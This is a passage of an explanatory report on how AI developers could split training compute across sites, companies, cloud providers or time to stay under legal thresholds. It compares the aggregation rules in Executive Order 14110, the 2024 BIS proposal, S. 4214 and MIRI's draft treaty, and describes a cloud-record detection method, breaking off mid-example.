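# Splitting AI compute across sites and companies to stay under thresholds, and the aggregation rules that could stop it

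## Compute thresholds, computing clusters and what counts as splitting

A compute threshold is an amount of computing above which a legal duty applies. "Computing" here means either the arithmetic that trains an AI model or the machines able to do that arithmetic. The duty may be to report to a government, to test a model for dangerous abilities or to apply for a license. Computing that exceeds a threshold in total can consist of parts that each fall below it. The parts may be divided among sites, companies or cloud services, or they may run one after another. An aggregation rule determines when to add such parts together before comparing them with the threshold. Cash reporting, air pollution control and merger law all have such rules, and lawmakers have started to write them for AI.

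### Why regulators count computing

A numerical threshold makes it easier to decide which AI developers a law should cover. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity, such as the computing used in training, with a set value and applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. The law journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains why computing is a suitable measure. Models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, and nobody can train a leading model without large amounts. Developers can estimate the amount before training starts, and an outsider can in principle check it afterwards. Large amounts are also so expensive that a high threshold does not affect universities and small companies. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that big training runs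 draw enough power for outsiders to detect and that governments can restrict access to advanced chips.

Training compute is a rough measure of a model's capability. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. A model just below a fixed threshold this year may therefore match one that was well above it two years ago. For this reason, the article recommends updating the threshold and using it as a filter that leads to closer examination.

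Developers can also reach high capability with less training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) summarizes work by Pistillo and Villalobos on techniques for doing this, such as building on an existing model and using more compute when the model answers. Most of these techniques reduce the amount of compute that counts toward a threshold. Splitting leaves the total unchanged and only divides it across sites or companies, so a rule that adds the parts together can counter it.

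### A total and a speed

FLOP, short for floating-point operations, measures the total number of arithmetic operations that machines perform. FLOP/s is the number a machine can perform each second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares the total to the distance a car has traveled. FLOP/s would then be the car's speed.

Thresholds for training runs are based on the total number of operations. The EU AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Thresholds for clusters are based on speed or a proxy for it. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set one at 10²⁰ operations per second. Papers spell the units differently, which can confuse readers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) uses FLOPS for speed, while Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*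 uses FLOPs for both the total and the speed.

One equation connects the total and the speed:

C = N × r × u × t

C is the total FLOP of a training run, N the number of chips, r the FLOP/s that each chip can reach, u the fraction of that speed which the run achieves in practice, and t the time in seconds. A training threshold applies to C and a cluster threshold to N × r. At full speed, a cluster rated at 10²⁰ FLOP/s would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. A cluster a tenth as fast would stay far below a 10²⁰ threshold and still reach the same total in under four months. (Real runs take longer, because u is always below one.)

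Spreading the chips evenly over ten clusters gives each cluster a tenth of the capacity but leaves C unchanged, so a training threshold still applies if someone adds up the compute for the whole run. Splitting the training time into separate periods can matter for a training threshold, because each period may be counted as a separate run. It has no effect on a cluster threshold, since the capacity exists whether or not anyone is using it.

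Some drafters set thresholds in chips or megawatts instead of FLOP/s. Under a draft US rule described by Reuters (Freifeld, 2026), exports of 200,000 chips or more could face extra conditions. An international agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would require owners to register any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, calls it the most restrictive proposal in the literature. Electrical power can stand in for a chip count, and Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, equate 10 megawatts (MW) with roughly 10,000 H100s. But a power threshold would also cover data centers that don't train AI, such as those storing bank records, and as chips improve, the same power supports more FLOP/s.

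### Clusters, and hardware that reports on itself

A cluster is a set of AI chips networked so that they can work on one job. The network matters as much as the chips, because chips training one model together have to keep exchanging results. According to Rahman, developers prefer to concentrate the chips because this allows fast links among all of them, keeps maintenance staff in one place, and provides shared memory that helps a run survive hardware failures. Researchers have since reduced the data that chips must exchange during training, so a cluster no longer has to be in a single building.

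Attestation is a signed statement from hardware about its identity, configuration or activity, which an outsider can check. The manufacturer fuses a secret key into the chip. The chip takes a measurement, such as a digital fingerprint of its startup firmware, and signs it with the key. A verifier then checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one approved firmware would produce. According to Ansari, the H100 already has the main components for this. Cluster attestation would cover a whole group of chips and the links between them, which is much harder, and Ansari considers the existing technology better suited to a single chip than to a training run over thousands.

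### Four ways to divide a whole

A single order of AI chips can be split across several sites. Nscale, a British company, plans to supply Microsoft with about 200,000 AI chips at four data centers in the United States and Europe, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by TrendForce. An inspector who visited one of these data centers would see only part of the order.

Compute at a single site can also be split among legal entities. Suppose a holding company builds two 15 MW halls side by side and puts each into its own subsidiary, perhaps because different banks are financing them. If a duty begins at 20 MW and the regulator measures each company's capacity separately, the duty applies to neither subsidiary, even though the two halls total 30 MW.

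Cloud customers can split their computing among providers. If no cloud company has 6,000 chips free, a start-up that needs that many for a month may rent 3,000 from each of two. Both providers keep detailed billing records, but Ansari notes that such records cover only the individual provider's own service, so each provider sees only a customer with 3,000 chips.

A developer can also split training over time. For example, a laboratory could train a model with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the spring, then train it further on new data with the same amount in the fall. Each stage is below 10²⁵ FLOP, but the total is 1.2 × 10²⁵. Whether this counts as one run or two depends on how the law treats successive stages; the EU Act counts the cumulative amount. The problem is harder when a developer describes the stages as unrelated projects, a possibility that *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*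 (2025) raises in its design for counting FLOP in hardware. The proposed log would also record data that enters the cluster from outside, because that data can contain the results of earlier computing.

The Nscale order is spread over several sites, and the company that supplies the chips is different from the company that will use them. A rule that aggregates sites under one owner would address the split across sites but might still attribute the whole order to the wrong company.

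### Splitting and structuring

Splitting here means any division that puts each part below a threshold the whole would exceed, whatever the reason. Structuring, a term from cash reporting law, means splitting to avoid the duty that the threshold triggers.

The distinction matters because companies spread their hardware for reasons unrelated to regulation, such as access to power. Rahman cites a 2025 study by Sevilla and Troynikov which found that a developer could get around the limits of local power grids by linking large data centers. The study's example has 23 sites connected by 4,800 km of fiber-optic cable and drawing 10 gigawatts in total. The sites would average more than 400 MW each, many times a 20 MW threshold, so splitting the hardware this way would not help a developer avoid such a rule.

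Operators also spread compute across sites for resilience. The UK government's *Data centres* policy paper recounts how two separate data centers serving one British hospital trust failed in the same heatwave in July 2022, taking down most clinical computer systems at three hospitals. An operator wanting to avoid this might well put its next site in a different region. Companies may also expand at a separate site because they cannot always buy the land next door.

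So division alone does not prove purpose. Evidence about the decision would, such as a memorandum that gives the threshold as the reason for a second site. Lawmakers can write an aggregation rule, which joins the parts whatever the motive, or an anti-avoidance clause, which disregards an arrangement made to escape a duty. An anti-avoidance clause requires the regulator to prove what a company intended. An aggregation rule does not, but it also catches operators who had good reasons to spread out. The burden on those operators seems small if they only have to file a report, since nobody is accusing them of anything, but it is much greater if they have to stop building.

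### What to add, on what link, and who adds it

Anyone drafting an aggregation rule must settle what to add, what link between the parts justifies adding them, and who can calculate the total. Senator Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a bill that would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passes safety laws, is a useful example.

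The bill's definition treats buildings, equipment and other fixed items such as server racks as one facility if they meet two conditions. They must be on a single site or on "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected sites", and they must have the same owner or operator, or owners and operators that are affiliates. A company's affiliate is an entity that controls it, is controlled by it or is under common control with it, meaning that one person or company can direct the decisions of both. The combined facility falls under the moratorium if its capacity or peak load is above 20 MW and it has high-power racks or liquid cooling. It also falls under the moratorium, whatever its power, if it is used to develop or run AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define.

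Under the power test, the holding company's two halls count together as 30 MW because they are neighbors with one parent, so the moratorium applies to them, assuming they have the racks or the cooling. If one hall were 300 km away, the result would depend on whether the two were "otherwise connected". The definition gives no test for this, so a fiber link might or might not be enough. The capacity used by the start-up would not be added together, because its two cloud providers own and operate the machines and neither controls the other. The laboratory's use of two training stages doesn't affect the result, because the test measures electrical capacity.

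According to TrendForce, the draft export rule reserved its strictest treatment for more than 200,000 chips "owned by a single company in one country". Under that wording, a company's chips in two countries would not have counted toward the same total, however closely the company connected them.

To help add up the compute, Sanders would let the Secretary of Energy issue subpoenas, send written questions and carry out inspections, and would require quarterly reports that include every financial vehicle involved in operating each center. These are strong tools for tracing owners, but they would help much less with customers. An owner knows its own sites and a cloud provider knows what each customer rents from it, but in the start-up's case only the start-up knows both halves of the total. Ansari finds that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on figures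 that developers report themselves, without an independent technical check. Even if a rule defines the link broadly, the company it regulates may still be the only one with all the numbers.

### Duties in force and duties proposed in December 2026

The main AI thresholds now in law measure training compute. The EU AI Act's threshold is in force, and California and New York have passed their own statutes. The United States briefly had a reporting duty for computing clusters under the 2023 executive order, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) would have written reporting duties for models and clusters into regulations, but it was still a proposal when the order was revoked. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft export rule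 on March 13, 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

Two bills in Congress would base legal duties on electrical power. One is the moratorium bill, listed in U.S. Congress records as S.4214 and dated March 25, 2026. The other, from Senator Mark Warner, would require data centers with a demand of 25 MW or more to disclose their water and electricity use. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, rates Warner's bills unlikely to pass in their current form before this Congress ends. It also notes that his companion bill on frontier models defines those models by what they can do and has no fixed compute threshold.

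Britain is closer to a binding rule. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would cover data centers of 1 MW or more, or 10 MW or more if the owner runs the center solely for its own needs. Operators would have to notify the regulator, Ofcom, and report serious incidents. The UK government paper gives these thresholds per data center and doesn't describe a way to add up an operator's sites, so a company with two private centers of 6 MW each would apparently be outside the rule. The House of Commons considered amendments from the House of Lords on November 24, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The data center duties will need secondary legislation after the bill becomes law.

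Singapore's parliament has already passed its Digital Infrastructure Bill. Lee (2026), in *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules*, reported in October that about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centers will need licenses under the bill, and that fines can reach $1 million or 10 percent of a firm's turnover in Singapore. Like the British bill, it covers the security and resilience of data centers regardless of what their machines compute.

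## Three legal definitions of a computing cluster

A cluster threshold can't be applied without a rule for which machines count as one cluster. Chips in the same room clearly belong together, but chips in a neighboring building, or in one owned by a sister company, may not. Three texts define a cluster differently. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 defined it mainly by building. Senator Sanders's moratorium bill, S. 4214, defines it by location and ownership. A draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization in Berkeley, California, defines it by the network between the chips and the work they do together. None is in force. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, the bill went to a Senate committee in March 2026, and no government has adopted the treaty.

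### Executive Order 14110: one data center

In the order, which the Federal Register (2023) printed in full, Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed "a potential large-scale computing cluster". The reports had to give the location and total computing power of each cluster. The Secretary was supposed to write a technical definition and update it regularly. Until then, a default definition applied to any set of machines that met three conditions:

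- They were "physically co-located in a single datacenter".
- They were "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s" (gigabits per second, a measure of how fast a link carries data).
- They had a theoretical maximum capacity of 10²⁰ integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI.

The word "transitively" means the definition also covers indirect links. If machine A has a fast link to B, and B has one to C, then A and C belong to the same set even if no cable joins them directly. Without this word, an owner could argue that a hall of several thousand machines was really a collection of small groups, since each machine connects directly to only a few others.

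A set of machines had to meet all three conditions to count as a cluster, so no cluster could extend beyond one data center. A company with 60,000 H100 chips in each of two data centers had two clusters, however fast the connection between them. The clause did not define "single datacenter", which matters on a campus where several buildings share a fence, a power supply and an operator.

Machines in the same data center and on the same fast network formed one cluster, regardless of who owned them. Whoever possessed the cluster had to report it, but if two companies each possessed half, the clause did not specify which of them had to report.

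The limit was high. An H100 performs about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, so reaching 10²⁰ FLOP/s takes

10²⁰ ÷ (9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 101,000 chips.

If a cluster just below the limit achieves 40 percent of its theoretical speed, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes

10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10²⁰) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days.

The order's threshold for reporting a model was also 10²⁶ FLOP, which a cluster too small to report could reach in about a month. The developer still had to report any model above that threshold, wherever the training took place. The cluster reports were for showing the government where large capacity existed before anyone trained a model on it.

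The figure of 101,000 chips also depends on how operations are counted. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers. Nvidia's ratings double again if they include sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero. Counting 8-bit operations would lower the limit to about 51,000 chips, and including sparsity as well would lower it to about 25,000. The phrase "for training AI" might restrict the count to number formats that developers use in training, but the clause didn't specify any formats.

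Biden used the same clause again in a provision on foreign customers of American cloud companies. The companies would have had to report any foreign customer's training run that exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP on a cluster meeting the three conditions. The single-data-center condition mattered much more here because it also restricted the training threshold. A run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP split equally between two data centers would apparently have been outside the provision. Harned, writing while the order was in force, warned that advances in distributed training might allow developers to train frontier models without triggering the cluster rules. The single-data-center condition limited the 10²⁶ threshold only for these cloud reports, not for the developer's own duty, although Harned described it as a general limit.

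### The 2024 proposal: no building, faster links

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that would have collected the reports, left the order's single data center requirement out of its proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024). Under the proposal, machines formed a cluster if they were connected, directly or through other machines, by data center networking faster than 300 Gbit/s and had a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations per second. Two data centers with a fast enough link could therefore form one cluster at any distance. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a similar definition. According to Harned, it used the order's numbers but did not require a single data center.

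The Bureau invited comments on the new definition but gave no reason for removing the building requirement or tripling the link speed. Removing the building requirement allows more machines to count together, while the higher speed excludes some that the order would have included. For example, a data center whose machines communicated at 200 Gbit/s would have met the order's network condition but not the new one.

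The proposal also left some doubt about links between cities, because the text of the regulation still referred to "data center networking", while the Bureau's introduction referred only to "networking". A company could have argued that a long-distance fiber line is not data center networking. Neither the order nor the proposal specified whether the speed applied to each cable or to all the cables between two machines combined. Four 100 Gbit/s cables carry 400 Gbit/s together, but no single cable exceeds 100 Gbit/s, let alone 300.

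The Bureau resolved part of the counting problem by excluding sparsity and specifying that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations. It did not specify a number format, so an owner might still have had to choose between the 16-bit and 8-bit ratings.

The biggest remaining gap was the lack of a rule for companies under common control. The duty would have applied to each "covered U.S. person", a term that included American citizens and permanent residents, anyone in the United States, and organizations formed under American law, along with their foreign branches. Suppose a parent company places 60,000 H100s in one subsidiary and 60,000 in another, in two buildings with a 400 Gbit/s link. The machines form a cluster of 120,000 chips, but neither subsidiary possesses all of it. The Bureau could have argued that the parent possesses both halves, or that the subsidiaries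 count as one company, since its definition of a company included "any other organized group of persons". Neither reading is certain from the wording. A foreign subsidiary would have been even harder to cover, because it is a separate company under foreign law and so not a branch.

Companies would have reported every quarter on clusters they had acquired or planned to acquire within six months. They would then have had 30 days to answer the Bureau's questions. The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and that all new respondents would together spend 5,000 hours a year on the survey. With so few companies, the Bureau could have resolved many doubtful cases by asking them.

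It would still have depended on companies to recognize that they had a cluster. *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024), written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, recommended a chip registry to track large aggregations of hardware. A registry of owners and locations would have given the Bureau a starting point for calculating its own totals, but the Bureau would also have needed to know how the chips were connected.

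### S. 4214: neighboring sites under common control

The Sanders bill defines an AI data center by its sites, its owners or operators, and its size or use, with no minimum network speed. Its wording resembles the Clean Air Act test for when nearby emission units count as one source, which also considers where the units are and who controls them.

The ownership condition applies "regardless of whether the site is a single-occupant or multi-occupant facility". In many data centers, a landlord provides the space, power and cooling, and tenants bring their own servers. If the landlord operates a 50 MW building, the whole building can count as one data center even if no tenant uses more than 3 MW. The moratorium covers upgrades as well as construction, so a small tenant might be unable to install better racks. The definition also covers server racks, so racks that one company owns in two neighboring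 buildings could count together even if the buildings have different landlords.

A facility must then meet either the 20 MW power test or the use test. The power test also requires that the facility be able to deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack, or have cooling that circulates liquid to individual components or submerges them. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 20 MW corresponds to about 20,000 H100s, a fifth of the order's limit. The rack and cooling conditions make the test less likely to cover ordinary data centers. A large air-cooled facility that stores bank records on low-power racks would not meet it. A liquid-cooled supercomputer for weather forecasting would meet it if it drew more than 20 MW, even if no one used it for AI.

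The use test covers facilities "used for the development or operation of artificial intelligence models at scale". Operation includes running a finished model to answer users' questions. The sentence does not define "at scale" or make clear what has to be large. If it is the developer's whole project, a 5 MW site that performs a tenth of a large training run meets the test without being combined with other sites. If it is the work at the individual facility, the same site might be too small. The first interpretation would make the bill much harder to evade by splitting, but it would also cover very small sites, so operators would need to know which interpretation applied before building.

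The definition also leaves unclear whether planned buildings count. Suppose a company owns a 12 MW hall and plans another of the same size next door. Together they would exceed 20 MW, but the definition covers buildings that "are located" on the sites, and the second hall does not exist when construction begins. A court would probably consider the finished project, because otherwise the moratorium would do little to prevent expansion in stages. The bill would be clearer if it referred to planned capacity directly.

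The definition applies only to the bill's moratorium section. Another section would ban exports of computing hardware for use in an "artificial intelligence data center" in countries without comparable laws, but does not define that term. A court might borrow the moratorium's definition or treat each foreign building separately. The choice could make little practical difference, because the export ban also covers hardware for training or deploying AI models at scale elsewhere.

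### What "otherwise connected" could cover

If there is more than one site, the sites must be "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected." Contiguous sites touch, and adjacent sites are next to each other or nearby. "Otherwise connected" must cover something more, or the phrase would be redundant. It might include physical links, such as a private road or shared cooling pipe, or electrical links, such as a shared substation or private power plant. It could also mean a data link, or even that the machines at both sites are working on the same job.

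American courts often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific words before it. "Contiguous" and "adjacent" both describe location, so this approach favors reading the general phrase to mean physical and perhaps electrical links. The phrase would still add something to the list, since it would group together sites that are some distance apart but share a pipe or a private power line.

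A data link is harder to fit into the definition. Almost every data center has an internet connection, so if any data link were enough, all of a company's sites would count as connected and the location condition would exclude nothing. A workable version would need a limit, such as a minimum speed or a dedicated cable. The order and the MIRI treaty both set a minimum speed, but Sanders provides neither kind of limit.

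The bill's purpose gives some support to both interpretations. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office described the aim as a pause in AI development for the safety of humanity. Given that aim, it makes sense to count distant buildings together if they train one model. But before the moratorium could end, Congress would also have to ensure that new data centers do not raise electricity bills or harm the environment, and that local communities can reject them. For these purposes, it makes sense to count two halls on the same substation together even if no data passes between them, but not two halls in different states.

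The reporting provisions slightly favor the local interpretation. The Secretary of Energy's quarterly reports would have to include each center's energy use and its agreements on land and utilities, which could show that two sites share a power supply. The reports would not have to cover network links, so the Secretary would have to use the bill's investigative powers to find them. A shared power supply therefore looks like a stronger basis than a fiber link for counting two sites as one, but the wording permits either.

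The question may never reach a court, because the bill may not pass. It was unlikely to advance in either chamber when Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced it, according to AP's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026).

### MIRI's draft treaty: chips that can work together

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition of states to stop the development of AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for runs above 10²² FLOP. States would also have to place every "covered chip cluster" in a facility that the coalition monitors.

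A cluster is covered if it exceeds 16 H100-equivalents, which is far below the other limits. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab.

The treaty has a more exact unit than the order. One H100-equivalent is 989 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, or a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,824. TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second and without sparsity, by the number of bits in each number:

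989 × 16 = 15,824.

If the chip runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, its speed multiplied by the number of bits stays almost the same. An owner can therefore barely change a cluster's measured size by choosing another number format.

Under the treaty, chips form a networked cluster if they are "physically co-located", have more than 25 Gbit/s of total bandwidth between separate machines, or are "networked to perform workloads together". Any one of these links is enough, whereas the order required chips to meet both a location test and a network speed test. The treaty appears to require at least one link, although it covers "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" above the limit, which read literally includes unconnected chips. Another article allows smaller stockpiles to remain unmonitored if nobody networks or aggregates them into a covered cluster, which would make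 little sense if unconnected chips already counted together.

Under the treaty, chips can be co-located without being cabled together or having the same owner. One of its examples is three servers in the same building with eight H100s each, 24 in total. These would count even if three unrelated tenants owned them. The treaty places the duty on the state, which avoids the order's problem of deciding which owner has to report. The state would then have to decide what to require of the landlord and the tenants.

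Scher and colleagues chose 25 Gbit/s because it is faster than internet connections outside data centers, so ordinary people would be unlikely to exceed it by accident. They also wanted it low enough to make training across several small clusters difficult. Since the figure is a sum, dividing a connection among several cables would not reduce it. It is less clear which connections to add up. Many ordinary internet connections could together exceed 25 Gbit/s if the sum covers every connection in a large group, but not if it applies to each pair of machines.

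The link through shared work is the broadest of the three because it has no minimum speed or maximum distance and applies regardless of who owns the chips. It could extend beyond data centers to a project in which volunteers lend their home computers to train a model. According to MIRI's summary, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer computers, so about 50 to 160 of those computers would equal 16 H100s. The group could therefore exceed the limit even though no volunteer would alone. This result may be intended, since such a group could train a model.

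The treaty also has an anti-avoidance clause, unlike the order's cluster definition and S. 4214. States must not "disaggregate, conceal, or otherwise reassign chips" to evade the duty to consolidate clusters or to stop a set of chips from counting as a covered cluster. Chips outside the monitored facilities must not move from site to site to defeat monitoring. These rules bind states, so each state would need its own law to impose them on companies.

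The low limit is meant to support the treaty's limits on training. At 40 percent utilization, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the banned total of 10²⁴ FLOP, which Scher and colleagues consider infeasibly slow for illegal training. The margin is smaller for models that already exist when the treaty takes effect, because the limit on further training is 10²³ FLOP, which the same cluster could reach in about six months. Even so, the cluster limit constrains training much more than the order's did, since a cluster just below the order's limit could finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 29 days.

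### The memory limit and the problem of proof

In April 2026, MIRI added a second measure of size, so a cluster now also counts if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes (GB) of memory in total, as much as 16 H100s at 80 GB each. If a future chip had the H100's speed but 160 GB of memory, the memory limit would reduce the number allowed outside monitoring from 16 to eight.

Distributed training, in which separate clusters each do part of the work on one model, prompted the change. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) reports simulations indicating that large-scale training across clusters below the old limit was feasible, and that a memory limit would make it considerably more expensive and easier to detect. The treaty's commentary still describes memory as less important than speed, which is compatible with the amendment if memory is only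 a second limit.

The old definition already covered such training, because the clusters would have been "networked to perform workloads together", but this was hard to prove. MIRI notes that "forbidden things aren't necessarily enforceable". An inspector who finds one small cluster sees hardware that is legal by itself, and the owner can deny that it belongs to anything larger. The memory limit helps because an inspector can count chips and look up their memory without knowing what they were used for. It does not prove that two clusters are connected if each is small enough to be legal. MIRI relies on whistleblowers, short-notice inspections and the initial tracking of existing chips for that. It concludes that a secret operation would be very unlikely to stay hidden, but this assumes that states find most chips when the treaty begins.

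*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) is less definite about the amendment. Barnett, who co-wrote the treaty, thinks a memory limit might be enough. If it were not, governments could lower the permitted size of unmonitored clusters, but they would then have to track more small owners and intrude on them more. Internet providers could also look for suspicious data transfers, although a capable adversary might defeat this.

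Under the treaty, the head of its technical body could immediately change the size at which clusters are covered if delay posed a security risk, but the change would expire after thirty days unless the treaty's executive council approved it. Under the order, the Secretary of Commerce could revise the definition after consulting other departments. S. 4214 fixes its numbers in the statute and gives nobody the power to update them, so Congress would have to amend the law if chips came to need much less electricity for the same computing power.

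### Comparing the links

The H100 figures below are based on 16-bit speed for the order, the proposed rule and the treaty, and on Koopmanschap and Barten's power estimate for the bill.

| Text | What joins the machines | Size limit | Approximate size in H100s | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | One data center and links above 100 Gbit/s | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 101,000 | Report to the government |
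| 2024 proposed rule | Data center networking above 300 Gbit/s | More than 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 101,000 | Report every quarter |
| S. 4214 | A single site or neighboring or "otherwise connected" sites, with common control | More than 20 MW with dense racks or liquid cooling, or AI use at scale | 20,000 under the power test | Stop construction and upgrades |
| MIRI treaty | Co-location, links above 25 Gbit/s or shared work | More than 16 H100-equivalents or 1,280 GB of memory | 16 | Move to a monitored facility |

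The link between sites matters less when the size limit is low. Suppose a company has 60,000 H100s in each of two cities, connected by a 400 Gbit/s fiber line. Under the order, the company does not have to report either site, because they are in separate buildings. The proposed rule would probably have counted them as one reportable cluster of 120,000 chips. Under S. 4214, the meaning of "otherwise connected" makes no difference here, assuming each site has the racks or cooling, because each uses about 60 MW and exceeds the power limit alone. The treaty would also cover each site alone, since each is thousands of times over its limit. A low limit therefore makes the aggregation rule less important, but it also covers many more owners. The treaty's broad definition matters mainly for groups of very small clusters, which are also the hardest to find.

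The choice of link matters more when separate companies work together. If two unrelated companies each supplied a 15 MW site for one training run, S. 4214 would not add the sites together, even if a fast cable connected them, because neither company controls the other. The treaty would treat them as one cluster because of the shared work, even if neither site were large enough to count alone. Two 15 MW halls with the same owner on one plot would count together under the bill's power test, even if they had no data connection and did unrelated work. The bill suits a regulator concerned with the local effects of data centers, while the treaty suits one concerned with what the chips could train.

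The links also require different evidence. A building has an address, and company records can often show who controls it. An inspector can measure a network's capacity from its cables and switches, but not how much of that capacity is used. Shared work is closest to what a limit on AI training is meant to control, but identifying it takes records of what the machines did, because two clusters can look the same from outside whether they are training one model or two.

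## Finding a divided training run in cloud providers' records

Cloud providers already hold some of the records needed to identify a divided training run, because they bill customers for chip time and monitor their own machines. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes using these records to find a run that a customer has split among several jobs (pieces of work submitted to a provider's machines), accounts or providers. The paper calls this practice compute structuring and concludes that providers could probably detect it with measurements that most of them already make.

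The method is an aggregation rule written as an algorithm. It adds certain jobs together and flags the customer for inspection if the total is too large. Like other aggregation rules, it applies regardless of motive.

### Five assumptions

Most of the method's assumptions come from an earlier paper, *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024). It proposes that cloud providers help regulators oversee AI developers, much as banks help them oversee people who move money.

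Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten providers can train a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced. Few companies can afford the hardware, so a regulator would have few sets of records to combine. But a customer who splits a run needs only providers that can each handle part of it. Training with 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days takes about 29,000 H100s at 40 percent utilization, while a provider doing a tenth of the work would need 2,900. More companies have 2,900 chips than 29,000, so the regulator would need records from more providers than the assumption suggests.

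They also assume that providers can measure each job without reading the customer's code or data. This is probably the safest of the five assumptions. Billing records show which chips a customer rented and for how long, and *Governing Through the Cloud* describes them as very hard or impossible for a customer to alter. Providers also track power use and network traffic to keep their machines running, and some record how busy each chip is.

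The next two assumptions are that providers know who their customers are and that they report large jobs to one another or to a central body. Providers already collect names, addresses and payment details, although customers can falsify much of this. A US rule proposed in January 2024 would have required identity checks on foreign customers, but AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists it as not enacted (*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, 2024). Seferis and Fist acknowledge that shared reporting exists only in part. They consider it technically easy and think the main difficulty is getting governments to agree.

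Finally, Seferis and Fist assume that a developer wants to finish training within about 18 months. A typical run takes about 100 days. If detection forced an evasive developer to spread its work over three years or more, they would count that as success, because other developers would have moved ahead and governments would have had time to react. But a model that is dangerous now could still be dangerous in three years, even though people would have had longer to prepare for it.

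### How the algorithm adds jobs together

The algorithm takes one customer's identity and a list of that customer's jobs. It then works through four steps:

1. Select the jobs that could be training. If the customer declares a job to be training, it counts. Otherwise, the provider compares the job's total operations, its average speed and the bandwidth between its machines with three limits. A job that reaches any of them is at least "potentially training", and a job that reaches none drops out.
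2. Add jobs that follow one another, and calculate their total operations and average speed.
3. Add jobs that run at the same time if they exchange more than a set amount of data.
4. Add successive and parallel jobs together, in case the customer has split the run both ways.

After each addition, the algorithm flags the customer if the total reaches the legal threshold or the average speed reaches a separate speed limit.

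The selection step's limit on total operations has to be much lower than the legal threshold, or it would exclude the pieces of a split run before anyone added them up. For a legal threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest selecting jobs of at least 10²⁴ FLOP. A customer who kept every job below this limit would need more than 100 jobs to reach the threshold, and the limits on speed and bandwidth would still apply to each one.

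When several groups of machines train copies of one model on different data, they have to combine their changes regularly, a step called synchronization. In ordinary training, each synchronization transfers an amount of data comparable to the model's size. Seferis and Fist therefore calculate the limit on data exchange by multiplying the size of a frontier model by the expected number of updates, then lowering the result by a few orders of magnitude as a safety margin.

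They also consider customers who disguise training as something else, such as a weather simulation. They answer that a customer can add false activity to a job but can't remove the operations that training requires. A limit on total operations therefore applies whatever the job looks like.

The algorithm links parallel jobs if they exchange data, which is fairly good evidence that they belong together and resembles the shared-work link in the MIRI treaty. It links successive jobs on weaker evidence, requiring only that they have the same customer. It doesn't check whether the second job continues training the model from the first, and it couldn't easily do so, because providers don't normally see the model. If a company trained three unrelated models one after another, the algorithm would add together the compute for all three.

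Even work on a single model can inflate the sum. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, note that developing a model may take two to four times as much compute in total as the training itself, because developers run experiments and refine their designs. A developer whose final run took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well below the threshold, might therefore have used up to 1.6 × 10²⁶ in all, and the algorithm could flag that developer.

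### A worked example

Suppose a laboratory rents 7,800 H100s from one provider for three successive jobs of 60 days each. The algorithm uses theoretical operations, which assume that every chip runs at full speed for the whole rental. Each job counts as

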